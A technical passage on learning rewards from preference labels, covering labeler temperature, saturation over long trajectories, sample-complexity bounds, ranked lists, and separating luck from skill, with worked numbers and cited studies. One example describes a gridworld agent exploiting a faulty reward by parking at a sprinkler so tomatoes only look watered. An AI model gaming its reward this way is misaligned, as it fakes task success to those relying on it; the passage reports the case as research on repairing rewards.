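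The asymmetry comes from how the learner treats mistakes. If a labeler never makes any, the true reward is among the best explanations of its answers, whatever β the learner assumes. But suppose the labeler once picks B in our example, where A leads by 2.5. Under the true reward, the probability of this answer is 44 percent if the learner assumes β = 0.1, 7.6 percent if it assumes β = 1, and one in 72 billion if it assumes β = 10. With β = 10, a single mistake therefore nearly rules out the true reward. Ghosal and colleagues advise underestimating β rather than overestimating it when a good estimate isn't available.

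A wrong β only rescales the learned reward if the learner can freely change the scale of its rewards. A neural network can shrink all its rewards to make up for too high a β, but a learner that chooses from a fixed list of candidates can't do so freely. Five answers are also too few to draw conclusions from the label frequencies.

A simple protection is to assume that some answers are random. Christiano and colleagues assumed that each answer had a 10 percent chance of being picked uniformly at random, so their model never gave a label a probability below 5 percent, however large the gap in return. Knox and colleagues tested a version that estimates the share of random answers from the data.

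β is harder to estimate from people than from a program. Ghosal and colleagues told people which reward to pursue and recorded their answers, though they concede that this may not work everywhere. In their study with seven people, an estimated β helped with demonstrations, where people had to steer through a slippery grid. It made little difference for comparisons, because people answered those almost perfectly. In simulations, the estimate also helped with some systematic biases, such as shortsightedness, but not when the simulated person was too optimistic about the odds of good outcomes.

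The assumed β also affects which queries an algorithm selects. Demonstrations are more informative than comparisons at high β, because a demonstration singles out one course of action from all those available, but they are less informative at low β. In one simulation, the labeler was erratic in demonstrations (β = 0.1) but very consistent in comparisons (β = 10). Knowing these values helped mainly by letting the learner select the right kind of feedback.

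### Doubling the temperature

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested how sensitive their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, is to the labeler's temperature. The method starts with a human-written reward function that may be faulty and adds a correction learned from preference labels. In the test, an agent should water tomatoes in a gridworld, but the faulty reward function also rewards standing at a sprinkler, from which the tomatoes only look watered. An agent trained on it goes to the sprinkler and stays there. Each label compares two whole episodes of 100 steps, with the difference in their returns divided by a temperature T, which was 1 in the main experiments.

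If the labeler gets a pair right 90 percent of the time, doubling T lowers that to 75 percent, because the odds fall from 9 to 1 to their square root, 3 to 1. Policies trained on the repaired reward earned lower true returns with T = 2, but performance was unaffected with T = 1.1. The result at T = 1.1 is not very reassuring, because that temperature only lowers 90 percent to 88. The test covers a single toy environment and doesn't show where between 88 and 75 percent performance starts to fall.

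We also can't tell from it whether wrong labels or a wrong scale caused the damage. Suppose the learner still assumes T = 1 when the labels come from T = 2. The total reward that best fits the labels is then half the true reward, but that total includes the original reward at full size. The correction therefore has to remove the reward for the sprinkler and also half of the correct reward for watering tomatoes. The method's loss discourages this second change by penalising corrections on pairs that the original reward ranked in agreement with the label, although the penalty fades as such pairs accumulate.

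The wrong labels also interfere with that penalty. A noisy label may contradict the original reward even when the reward ranks the pair correctly, and the method then treats the pair as evidence of a fault. For a pair that is labeled correctly 90 percent of the time, doubling the temperature raises the chance of a wrong label from 10 to 25 percent.

### Calibrating to a target probability

One can set β indirectly by choosing how often the labeler should be right. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) learn rewards for pandemic lockdowns, insulin doses and highway traffic, tasks whose original reward functions have very different units. In one version of the traffic task, no step earns more than 1, while a patient's death in the insulin task subtracts 10 trillion. With β = 1 for both, the label would be certain for any insulin pair in which only one patient dies, while many traffic labels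 might be close to 50/50.

Their learner compares imagined trajectories, described only by summed features such as the number of critical cases. The original reward functions can't score these, so the researchers first fit a substitute that ranks 500 real trajectories in the same order as they do. The substitute's scale is arbitrary because it is fit to noiseless rankings. They then rescale it until the Bradley–Terry model gives the better trajectory a 90 percent chance of being preferred, averaged over pairs drawn from those 500. Multiplying the rewards by ten beforehand would therefore not change the labels.

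In one of the traffic tasks, a reward learned from 1,000 noiseless labels was as accurate as one learned from 2,000 calibrated noisy labels. Each reward's ranking of real trajectories had a correlation of 0.90 with the true ranking. The two rewards were learned with different algorithms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise. Still, it gives no sign that the extra information in noisy labels made up for their errors.

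An average probability of 90 percent can describe very different sets of labels. If every pair has a probability of 90 percent, one can infer a good deal about the size of the return gaps from the label frequencies. The average is also 90 percent if four pairs in five are practically certain and the fifth is a coin toss, but then one can infer almost nothing about size from the labels. Reporting the spread of the probabilities along with their mean would be more informative.

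The result also depends on which trajectories go into the average. The 500 trajectories came from policies saved at various stages of training, so they probably ranged from poor to good. If typical gaps in such a set were 25, a target of 90 percent would require a β of about 0.09, and the labeler would prefer A to B in our example only 55 percent of the time. If all the gaps were 2.5, β would be 0.88. For the same reason, a β calibrated on 50-step segments is usually too high for 500-step trajectories, where the gaps are larger.

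## Why longer trajectories make labels nearly certain

If policy A earns d more reward than policy B at every step, its lead over L steps is d·L. The Bradley–Terry model then gives A a probability of

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·d·L))

Length and β both multiply the exponent, so making the trajectories ten times longer has the same effect as making β ten times larger. For the two walking robots, with d = 0.05 and β = 1, each extra step cuts the odds of a label for B by about 5 percent, and every 46 extra steps divide them by ten. The probability of a label for A therefore rises from 0.92 at 50 steps to about 1 − 10⁻¹¹ at 500.

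This assumes that the gap in return between two trajectories grows by the same amount, d, at every step. With random rewards, the gaps for individual pairs would vary around d·L, and under some reward schemes the gap hardly grows with length.

### Where the gap stops growing

If the only reward is one point at the end of the episode for finishing the task, a success returns 1 more than a failure whether the episode lasts 50 steps or 500. With β = 1, the success is preferred in 73 percent of labels. Longer episodes may change how often each robot finishes, but they don't make the label on a given pair more certain.

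Discounting also limits the gap. With a discount factor γ, a steady lead adds up to

gap = d·(1 − γ^L) / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99, A's lead is 1.98 after 50 steps and 4.97 after 500, and it can never exceed 5. At least one label in 150 therefore goes to B, however long the trajectories are. However, the first 200 of 500 steps hold 87 percent of the total weight, so the labeler nearly ignores the steps near the end. If every reward were ten times larger, A's lead could reach 50, and the labels would again become nearly certain.

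### How much one label reveals about d

Nearly certain labels reveal little about the size of d, and Fisher information, a standard statistical measure, shows how little. The more information each label carries about d, the fewer labels one needs to estimate d to a given accuracy. For a label sampled from the Bradley–Terry model, the calculation has three steps:

1. A small change in d changes P by β·L·P(1 − P) times as much.
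2. The variance of a single label is P(1 − P).
3. The information is the square of the first quantity divided by the second, which is (β·L)²·P(1 − P).

As trajectories get longer, (β·L)² grows because small differences per step add up, but P(1 − P) shrinks, exponentially once the scaled gap is large. Setting the derivative of their product to zero gives a peak where the scaled gap x = β·d·L satisfies x·tanh(x/2) = 2, so x is about 2.4, the value mentioned earlier. For the walking robots, this peak is at 48 steps.

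| Steps | Return gap | Labels for B | Information about d per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 38% | 24 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 7.6% | 175 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.7% | 66 |
| 200 | 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 1.8 |
| 500 | 25 | 1 in 72 billion | 0.0000035 |

With 1,000 labels on 50-step segments, one can estimate d as 0.05 with a standard error of 0.0024. Reaching the same accuracy with 500-step trajectories would take around 50 billion labels.

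The best length depends on d, which varies between pairs of policies and which nobody knows in advance. If A led by only 0.005 per step, the best length would be 480 steps, and 50-step labels would be close to random.

The same problem occurs when training a reward model. Suppose the model has learned a lead of 0.02 per step instead of 0.05. On 50-step labels, its average loss is 0.12 higher than the correct model's, which is enough for training to move its estimate toward 0.05. On 500-step labels, the difference is only about 0.00005, because a predicted gap of 10 already gives the labels a probability of almost 1.

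### What saturated labels still reveal

The discussion so far concerns the size of A's lead. Long trajectories are very useful if we only want to know which policy is better. Suppose we know that the robots differ by 0.05 per step but not which one is better. A label favoring A multiplies the odds that A is better by 12 if the trajectories are 50 steps long, and by 72 billion if they are 500 steps long.

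Long trajectories don't always have large gaps in return. Two 500-step trajectories whose returns differ by 1 still get a 73/27 label. Closely matched pairs are informative even if the labeler never makes mistakes. Suppose a robot earns a reward for each delivery and receives a penalty for each collision. If the labeler prefers ten deliveries with four collisions to nine deliveries with none, the reward for a delivery must be more than four times the penalty for a collision. If the labeler also prefers nine deliveries with no collisions to ten with five, the reward must be less than five times the penalty. These two labels narrow the ratio of reward to penalty to between 4 and 5. A thousand comparisons between ten collision-free deliveries and no deliveries or collisions would not narrow it at all.

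Saturation removes the information in the label frequencies. A learner can make up for some of that loss by comparing trajectories with similar returns, but such pairs may be rare among long trajectories drawn at random from policies of different quality.

### Recovering the gap from repeated votes

Another option is to collect many votes on the same pair and invert the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate the difference in return from the vote share. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2024) uses this in a learning algorithm that needs no reward model. The algorithm shifts the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction, runs the old and the shifted policy, and collects M votes on each pair of trajectories. It then inverts the vote shares, averages the results over the pairs to estimate how much the shift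 improved the policy, and updates the parameters accordingly. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) applies the same inversion to segments.

The number of votes limits the gaps that this method can measure. With 50 votes and β = 1, the most lopsided result short of unanimity is 49 to 1, which corresponds to a gap of ln 49, or about 3.9. A unanimous vote corresponds to an infinite gap. For the walking robots, 50 votes would be unanimous on about 2 percent of pairs at 50 steps, 71 percent at 100 steps and practically every pair at 500. Each extra unit of gap requires 2.7 times as many votes, so at a gap of 25 it would take 72 billion votes to expect even one for B.

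Zhang and Ying avoid infinite estimates by trimming extreme vote shares. They scale rewards so that the average per step lies between 0 and 1, so the largest possible return, H, equals the number of steps. Under the Bradley–Terry model, their trimming rule turns a unanimous vote into an estimated gap of exactly H. For 500-step trajectories, the estimate is then 500 when the true gap is 25. Even at 50 steps, the few unanimous votes would each count as 50, and together they would add almost 1 to an average that should be 2.5. A tighter limit would prevent these jumps but understate every gap beyond it.

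The method is safer than this example suggests when the shifted policy behaves much like the old one, because most gaps are then small. But the published convergence rate treats the steepness of the inverse curve as a constant. For the Bradley–Terry model, that constant is about exp(H) at the trimming point, so a rate that looks moderate can leave out a very large factor when episodes are long.

### Why guarantees grow exponentially with the return

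The same exponential appears in theorems about how many labels a learner needs. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, explain where it comes from for language models that keep learning from new comparisons of their answers. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and R_max is the width of the range in which rewards can lie.

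The learner can estimate preference probabilities from labels, but it needs rewards. Dividing a small error in the probability P by the slope of the logistic curve gives the error in the reward gap between two trajectories. The slope is P(1 − P), so the error grows by a factor of 14 at a gap of 2.5, 22,000 at a gap of 10 and 72 billion at a gap of 25. A guarantee has to cover the largest possible gap, so the earlier bounds grew in proportion to exp(R_max). For a later method, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive confidence intervals whose width is still inversely proportional to the smallest slope, which can fall to around exp(−S) when reward gaps reach S.

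In these papers, a reward is a single score for a whole answer. If we apply the bounds to trajectories with a fixed range of rewards per step, R_max becomes the range of possible returns and grows in proportion to the trajectory's length.

Earlier researchers had suspected that the exponential was unavoidable. Chen and colleagues show that it depends on which answers the learner compares. Many algorithms compare the current model's answers with those of the initial model. As the current model improves, it wins nearly every time, and its merely good answers win about as often as its best ones. An algorithm called SE-POPO keeps raising the standard of comparison instead:

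1. Use the initial model as the opponent.
2. Train a policy for a fixed number of rounds on comparisons with the opponent's answers. The training objective includes a bonus for policies that might plausibly win more often.
3. Make the resulting policy the new opponent and train again. Repeat this about R_max times.

Even against a weak opponent, a policy that wins nearly as often as the best one must be better than the opponent by a constant amount. The opponent therefore improves in each stage until it is nearly as good as the best policy. A lemma then removes the exponential. As long as an answer's reward is at most 1 higher than the opponent's, its reward falls short of the best answer's by at most 20·R_max times its shortfall in win probability.

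The resulting bound grows with the seventh power of R_max rather than exponentially. This is a big improvement for long trajectories, but the bound is still large. At R_max = 25, the seventh power is about 6 billion and the exponential is about 72 billion. Ignoring all other factors, the exponential is smaller when R_max is between about 2 and 21. The main proof also assumes that preference probabilities are linear in known features, although Chen and colleagues extend the result to more general models.

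Their experiments support the idea about opponents more clearly than they support the full algorithm. After three rounds of training on an 8-billion-parameter language model, SE-POPO had a win rate of 73.3 percent on held-out prompts, compared with 72.4 percent for ordinary direct preference optimization. In a separate test, they trained one model on pairs of its own recent answers and another on pairs that always included an answer from the initial model. The two had similar win rates against the initial model, at 91.2 and 89.4 percent, but their average rewards were much further apart, at −0.02 and −2.63. (The published table has the two rewards swapped, which contradicts the accompanying text and the main results.) The win rate against a weak opponent therefore reflected little of the difference between the two models.

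### A reduction to ordinary reinforcement learning

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, come to a conclusion that sounds more optimistic. They prove that one can learn from preferences with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, at little or no extra cost. Their method places an interface between the algorithm and the labeler. It first records one trajectory from a random policy as a fixed reference and keeps a set of candidate reward functions. Whenever the algorithm asks for a trajectory's reward, the interface does the following:

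1. If all remaining candidates roughly agree on how much better the trajectory is than the reference, return that number without asking the labeler.
2. Otherwise, collect several votes on the trajectory against the reference.
3. Invert the average vote, limit the result to between −H and H, and return it as the reward.
4. Discard the candidates that fit the collected answers poorly.

The algorithm needs no more interaction with the environment than it would with real rewards, and the number of labels doesn't depend on how long it trains. But the proof requires that the true reward function is among the candidates, that the algorithm tolerates small errors in the rewards, and that the link function is known. The link function's slope must also be at least some positive number α everywhere from −H to H. Wang and colleagues show that without such a minimum, even unlimited labels may not identify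 the best policy, for example when the labeler always picks the larger return.

The number of labels needed grows as 1/α². For the Bradley–Terry model, α is proportional to β·exp(−β·H), so this number grows as exp(2·β·H)/β². With β = 1 and a maximum return of 50, the exponential alone is about 10⁴³. The claim of "little or no extra cost" therefore applies to interaction with the environment, and to labels only if the scaled returns stay small. For example, if the labeler compares single steps with rewards between 0 and 1, with the same β, the gap never exceeds 1 and the slope never falls below 0.197, so the number of labels no longer grows exponentially with H.

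Using a random policy as the reference makes the labels even more certain, because a competent policy will nearly always beat it. SE-POPO avoids such uninformative comparisons by updating its opponent.

### Dividing by length

Perhaps the most obvious remedy is to compare average rewards per step instead of sums. A's lead over B is then 0.05 at any length, but with β = 1 the labeler picks A only 51 percent of the time. Getting back to 92 percent requires β = 50. For trajectories of equal length L, using averages with β = 50 is the same as using sums with β = 50/L, which is 1 at 50 steps and 0.1 at 500.

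Either way, the information a label carries about d does not depend on the trajectory's length. In our example it is always 175, so it no longer collapses over long trajectories, but it doesn't grow with length either. Even over 500 steps, the labeler prefers B in one case in 13, although the returns differ by 25 and a program with access to them could identify the better trajectory with certainty.

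Making β proportional to 1/L also assumes that differences in return build up steadily. At β = 0.1, the labeler prefers a success worth one point to a failure only 52.5 percent of the time, down from 73 percent at β = 1. If two 500-step trajectories are identical except for a crash that costs 5 points, the labeler at β = 0.1 prefers the one with the crash 38 percent of the time. Many tasks depend on a few decisive moments, and scaling β this way makes the labels less reliable for those tasks.

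The learner also has to use the same length correction as the labeler. If the labels for 500-step trajectories were made at β = 0.1 but the learner assumes β = 1, it infers a lead of 0.005 per step instead of 0.05.

When trajectories differ in length, averaging the reward per step can reverse their order by return. A robot that earns 0.80 per step and falls over after 100 steps has a return of 80. One that earns 0.75 per step for 500 steps has a return of 375, but the robot that fell has the higher average. If every step has a reward of −1, a 10-step route and a 20-step route have the same average. Dividing both returns by the same number, such as the maximum episode length, preserves their order.

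### Probabilities as soft labels

A program that knows P could skip the random draw and save P as the label, because the cross-entropy loss accepts any μ between 0 and 1. Pooling the judgments of several human raters can also produce such soft labels, and *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes training a reward model until its predicted probabilities match the observed win rates.

For 50-step segments, a soft label is far more informative than a sampled one, because a single label of 0.924 gives the gap of 2.5 exactly, without counting wins over 1,000 labels. But soft labels also saturate. In the 32-bit arithmetic common in machine learning, a probability rounds to exactly 1 once the scaled gap exceeds about 17, so gaps of 25 and 250 produce identical labels. Higher precision delays the rounding but doesn't help training much, because the update is still proportional to the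 tiny difference between label and prediction.

Soft labels also make the experiment less realistic. The return gap can be calculated from an exact probability, so a learner given that probability is close to learning from rewards directly. People could approximate the probability only through repeated votes, and 50 votes are too few to distinguish 0.99 from 0.9999.

### Ranked lists

A learner can also infer something about the size of differences from how several trajectories compare. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) do this with ordinary labels of better, worse or equal in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, LiRE, builds a ranked list of segments. To place a new segment, it compares the segment with one in the middle of the list, moves to the better or worse half, and repeats until it finds the right position. Segments that tie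 share a rank. The reward model then trains on every pair in the list, including pairs that nobody compared directly.

If X ranks above Y and Y above Z, X must beat Z by more than it beats Y. The ranked list doesn't give the size of these margins, but the reward model must score all the segments in it on one scale. In the noiseless case, the pairs derived from the list add no information beyond the original labels. Sorting still selects useful comparisons, because each search ends among segments of similar rank, and these closely matched pairs remain informative when the labels for other pairs are nearly certain.

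Choi and colleagues tested LiRE on eight simulated robot-arm tasks, using stored data and 500 labels from a program. They also replaced the exponentials in the Bradley–Terry formula with the sums themselves, so that the probability of preferring trajectory 1 is R₁/(R₁ + R₂). Averaged over the eight tasks, the success rates were:

| Comparisons | Formula | 300 training passes | 5,000 training passes |
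|---|---|---|---|
| Independent pairs | Bradley–Terry | 40% | 57% |
| Ranked lists | Bradley–Terry | 46% | 75% |
| Independent pairs | Linear | 54% | not reported |
| Ranked lists | Linear | 75% | 81% |

Training on the true rewards reached 86 percent. At 300 passes, most of the gain depends on the linear formula, and lists alone add only 6 points. With longer training, lists add 18 points even under the Bradley–Terry model, so they seemed weak at 300 passes partly because the reward model was undertrained.

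The linear formula depends on the ratio of the returns, so A's predicted probability is 51.6 percent at both 50 and 500 steps. However, the formula requires all rewards to be positive, and adding a constant to every reward changes its predictions.

LiRE also did well in a small test with human labels. One of the researchers gave 200 labels per method for a button-pressing task. The success rate was 38 percent with independent pairs, 78 percent with lists, and 91 percent with lists and the linear formula.

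Sorting also has drawbacks. Each comparison depends on the previous answer, so several people can't label one list in parallel. LiRE also covers fewer segments for the same number of labels, about 0.47 per label compared with two for independent pairs. And it assumes that preferences are transitive, which even the program's labels violate. The program declares a tie when returns differ by less than 12.5, so segments with returns of 100 and 110 tie, as do 110 and 120, but 120 beats 100.

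All the segments in these experiments were 25 steps long. Longer trajectories would make sorting easier in one respect, since a Bradley–Terry labeler makes fewer mistakes when the gaps between returns are large. But a person would have to watch several 500-step trajectories to place each new one in the list.

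## When a higher return reflects luck or an easier start

So far in this example, policy A has earned exactly 0.05 more than policy B at every step, so only the labeler's noise could produce a wrong label. Real episodes vary more, and the variation changes the sum of rewards. A slippery patch can make the same action lead to a different state, the same step can give a different reward, and one robot may start on its feet while the other starts on its back.

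Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, show how to split a return exactly into its sources. Let V(s) be the return a policy can expect from state s, and Q(s, a) the Q-value of action a there. Without discounting, and with random rewards included, the split is

R = V(s₀) + Σ [Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)] + Σ [rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)]

V(s₀) is the value of the starting state. The first sum measures how good the agent's actions were compared with the policy's average action. The second sum measures luck, which is how much better each step turned out than expected given the action. When the terms are added, the values of the intermediate states cancel, which leaves the sum of the rewards.

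Suppose B starts in an easy state worth 41, acts as well as usual and gains 4 from good luck, for a return of 45. A starts in a state worth 40, gains 1 from its choice of actions and loses 4 to bad luck, for a return of 37. The labeler prefers B's episode, although A is better on average.

### Luck over 50 and 500 steps

If independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to the reward at every step, the noise over L steps has a standard deviation of √L in each return and √(2L) in the gap between two returns. A's average lead grows in proportion to L, faster than the noise. At 50 steps, the gap averages 2.5 with a standard deviation of 10, and A has the higher return in 60 percent of comparisons. At 500 steps, the gap averages 25 with a standard deviation of 32, and A has the higher return in 79 percent. Reaching 95 percent takes about 2,200 steps.

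Without noise, a label favoring A from a labeler with β = 1 multiplies the odds that A is the better policy by 12 at 50 steps and by 72 billion at 500 steps. With noise, it multiplies those odds by about 1.5 at 50 steps and 3.7 at 500.

Longer episodes help when luck varies during the episode, but not when it changes the reward equally at every step. For example, if each robot walks on a randomly chosen floor that raises or lowers its reward by the same amount at every step, the floor's effect grows as fast as A's lead. Longer episodes also help when one robot gets a one-off head start, because the effect of the head start stays the same size while A's lead grows. The table compares these cases, with the amount of luck in each chosen so that the gap has a standard deviation of 10 at 50 steps.

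| Source of luck | Standard deviation of the gap at 500 steps | A wins at 50 steps | A wins at 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off head start | 10 | 60% | 99.4% |
| New noise at every step | 32 | 60% | 79% |
| Same floor for the whole episode | 100 | 60% | 60% |

### Near-certain labels, uncertain policies

If one trajectory's return is 10 higher than the other's, the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 gives it a 0.99995 probability of being preferred. This is correct for a labeler that compares the two trajectories by their returns, but the difference in returns is much weaker evidence that one policy is better than the other.

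Suppose we know that two policies differ by 0.05 per step, but not which one is better. With new noise at every step, the gap is normally distributed around either +0.05·L or −0.05·L, with a variance of 2L. Dividing one density by the other gives the odds that the policy with the higher return is better:

odds = exp(0.05·gap)

For a gap of 10, the odds are 1.65 to 1, or a probability of 62 percent. L cancels, so this holds for both 50 and 500 steps. The formula is the Bradley–Terry model with β = 0.05, one-twentieth of the labeler's β. A gap would have to be about 200 to justify a probability of 99.995 percent. If the luck comes from the floor, the right β also shrinks with length. At 500 steps it is 0.005, and a gap of 10 gives a probability of only 51 percent.

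The harm depends on how the learner uses the label. A reward model can handle luck that is visible in the trajectory. If a robot finds a coin by chance, the model can learn that coins are valuable, and reinforcement learning will then account for how rarely the robot finds one. Noise that doesn't show up in the states is harder to handle. At 50 steps, the labels would favor A about 60 percent of the time, and a learner that assumes β = 1 would infer a gap of 0.4 instead of 2.5.

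Methods without a reward model can't leave the averaging to a later stage. Zhang and Ying point out that the derivation behind direct preference optimization holds only for one-step decisions or for environments where the same action in the same state always has the same result. Text generation meets this condition because adding a given word to a text always produces the same new text, but a walking robot doesn't because the same movement can have different results.

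### Why the order of outcomes is not enough

Even a reward model can go wrong if the labels contain only the order of the returns. In Knox and colleagues' earlier gamble, a safe action returned 0 and a risky one returned either w or -10 at even odds. Noiseless labels were the same for w = 11 and w = 9, although the risky action is better only if w is above 10. More labels wouldn't help, because they would repeat the same order. Knox and colleagues relate this to utility theory, in which a ranking of outcomes is not enough to choose between gambles.

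Labels based on segment regret distinguish the two cases. With w = 11, the risky action has an expected return of 0.5, the best available, so its regret is 0 whether it wins or loses. The safe action has a regret of 0.5. The labeler therefore prefers both risky segments to the safe one and is indifferent between the win and the loss. With w = 9, it prefers the safe segment to both risky ones. This works only if regret is computed from expected returns rather than actual outcomes. With actual outcomes and w = 11, the win would have a regret of −10.5 and the loss one of 10.5, so the labels would again rank the win first and the loss last.

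### The experiment with risky cells

Knox and colleagues also tested this in simulation, on five-by-five grids. Each ordinary move cost 1 point. Each grid had one safe cell, which ended the episode with 50 points, and one, two or seven risky cells, which ended it with a good or bad reward at even odds. For each grid, the researchers generated 3,000 pairs of segments with a random start and three random actions. They labeled the pairs by summed reward or by regret, with and without Bradley–Terry noise, and fitted a reward function to the labels. The table shows the number of grids, out of ten, where the resulting policy was near-optimal.

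| Good / bad reward | Average of a risky cell | Summed reward, noiseless | Summed reward, sampled | Regret, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / −50 | −24.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 / −50 | 475 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 100 / −1 | 49.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 / −1,000 | −450 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Luck caused little trouble in the grids where summed reward always worked. With rewards of 1 and −50, the safe cell is better than even a lucky result in a risky cell, so ranking the outcomes is enough to identify the better choice. With 100 and −1, a risky cell is worth almost as much as the safe one, so the choice between them hardly matters.

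The other two settings are a real test because they require opposite behavior. The agent should seek the risk when the rewards are 1,000 and −50 and avoid it when they are 100 and −1,000, but in both settings the good reward ranks above the safe cell and the bad reward ranks below an ordinary move. The sampled labels can't distinguish these settings either, because returns from different kinds of ending differ by at least 47, which saturates the labels. A learner that always avoided the risky cells would fail in the first setting and succeed in the second, which matches the results.

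The lottery argument can't fully explain why the noiseless labels failed in both settings, since always taking the risk would have succeeded in one and always avoiding it would have succeeded in the other. One possible reason is that noiseless labels also don't show how small the penalty for a move is. If the learned penalty is too large, the agent may head for the nearest exit, whether risky or safe.

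The perfect score for regret depends on labels computed from the expected returns of an optimal policy, so someone must already have solved the task. The experiment shows that these labels contain the necessary information, but not that anyone could obtain them for a new task.

### Giving both policies the same luck

With ordinary returns, the simplest correction is to start both episodes in the same state and use the same random seed, the number that determines a simulator's random events. The variance of the gap is then

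Var(gap) = Var(R_A) + Var(R_B) − 2·Cov(R_A, R_B)

If luck that helps one policy also helps the other, their returns have positive covariance, and part of the luck cancels when the returns are compared. *FlowCred* (2026) uses this to compare candidates when training a text-to-video system.

*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) calculates that if both returns have the same variance and a correlation of ρ, paired runs are equivalent to 1/(1 − ρ) times as many independent runs. For the walking robots, a correlation of 0.9 would raise A's share of wins at 50 steps from 60 to 79 percent, the same gain as making the episodes ten times longer. At 500 steps, it would raise the share from 79 to 99.4 percent. If the floor is the only source of luck, putting both robots on the same floor eliminates it.

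Sharma tested pairing in a simulated economy, comparing government policies trained with and without a universal basic income. The correlations between paired runs ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. Across 44 runs, the estimated effect on wealth inequality was −0.039 on the Gini scale, where 0 means perfect equality. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing and from −0.097 to 0.018 without it, so the effect was statistically significant only with pairing. However, each seed in that study controlled a whole training run. The correlation between two walking robots may be much lower, because once they act differently, the same random number may affect one robot's step and the other's fall.

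Pairing doesn't reduce the noise in a comparison if the two returns are uncorrelated, and it adds noise if they are negatively correlated, for example if the same wind helps one robot and hinders the other. Pairing also requires control over the randomness. A researcher can start two real robots in the same position but can't repeat every slip of a foot.

A matched pair also shows only which policy did better from one starting state. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) defines a policy's true success rate as an average over randomly drawn starting states. Both episodes in a pair should therefore begin from the same state, but that state should vary between pairs.

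### Averaging before comparing

One can also run several episodes with each policy and compare the average returns. With n episodes each, the standard deviation of the gap between the averages falls by a factor of √n. If the noise is independent at every step, a 95 percent chance of ranking A first takes 44 episodes of 50 steps per policy or 5 episodes of 500, which is roughly the same number of steps. If the luck comes from the floor, it takes 44 episodes at either length, so the 50-step episodes need only a tenth as many steps in total.

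The number of episodes needed to find the better policy varies greatly. In *Beyond Binary Success*, Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) compared policies trained with two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and DDPG, using a test that checks the evidence after every episode. The test needed 8 episodes per policy on a simulated running task. On a pole-balancing task, where the policies were close and their returns varied widely, it needed 267, and an older test needed 677. Trials with real robots usually number only 10 to 60 per policy, according to the 2025 study by Snyder's group. The policy that leads after five trials may fall behind later, so stopping as soon as the preferred policy leads produces false results unless the test allows for repeated checks.

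Averaging returns before comparing them can give a different preference from labeling many pairs of episodes and taking a majority vote. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, gives an example in which one action always earns 0, while another earns 1 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise. The second action wins 90 percent of comparisons but averages −1.1, so collecting more labels makes the majority more likely to favor the worse action. If we average the second action's rewards first, it beats 0 in 35 percent of comparisons when each average uses ten draws and in 11 percent when it uses 50. Longer episodes have the same effect if each contains many such draws.

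*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) attributes similar failures in methods that imitate high-return trajectories to a mismatch between the criterion for success and the goal. Here the criterion is to win often, while the goal is a high average return. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) introduced an earlier remedy for such methods, ESPER, which groups trajectories and replaces each one's return, which may reflect luck, with the group's average. When nothing is random, each trajectory is its own group and keeps its original return.

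Collecting more votes on one pair of episodes doesn't remove luck either. A thousand annotators may agree on which trajectory has the higher return, but they are all judging the same lucky run. In Zhang and Ying's convergence bound, the error from having few votes and the error from having few trajectories are separate terms, so reducing one doesn't reduce the other. *Sign-SZPO* uses 1,000 trajectories between policy updates for every algorithm it tests in a random gridworld, although each trajectory has only ten steps.

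Averaging also requires a record of which policy produced each episode, and stored datasets often lack one. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) shows that without this record, a learner can mistake differences between policies for randomness in the environment. The paper's method attaches the policy to each segment. Even with such records, a label comparing two averages covers dozens of episodes, so it gives little guidance about individual steps, and a human labeler would have to watch every episode.

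### Subtracting the start and the luck

If two episodes start from different states, we can subtract the expected return from each starting state before comparing them. Suppose a robot that starts on its feet collects 42 and one that starts on its back collects 36. If a reference policy would average 45 and 30 from these starts, the corrected scores are −3 and +6, so we would label the second robot's episode as preferred. Both expected returns must come from the same reference policy. If we subtracted each policy's own expected return instead, both policies would average zero, even if one were better.

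Estimating these expected returns takes extra data, and errors in the estimates can favor one kind of start. Yu makes a similar correction using only comparisons. Several trajectories start in the same state but soon reach different ones, so a later comparison partly reflects which trajectory is in the better state. Yu trains a second model to predict each comparison's result from the two states alone, then subtracts this prediction from the actual result. Yu proves that this leaves the average policy update unchanged, as long as the second model is trained only on earlier batches.

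Poker researchers also subtract the luck that comes later. After each card is dealt, a method called AIVAT estimates the value of the new situation, compares it with the average estimate over all the cards that could have been dealt, and subtracts the difference from the result. The average result stays correct even if the estimates are poor. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) reports that AIVAT reduced the number of hands needed by more than a factor of ten in its original tests. The poker program Pluribus lost money overall in its match against professionals, but the corrected results showed that it was the stronger player.

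*PokerSkill* (2026), which tests language models at poker, used 5,000 corrected hands to get the precision of about 150,000 uncorrected ones. Hands cost $70 to $300 per 1,000, so even at the lowest rate, this cuts the cost of testing one model setup from $10,500 to $350.

The value estimates must be fixed before anyone looks at the results. Kim and Sandholm deliberately tuned them on the Pluribus data and made all the players appear to win by a huge margin, which is impossible because one player's gain is another's loss. They could also make the same player appear to be either a significant winner or loser.

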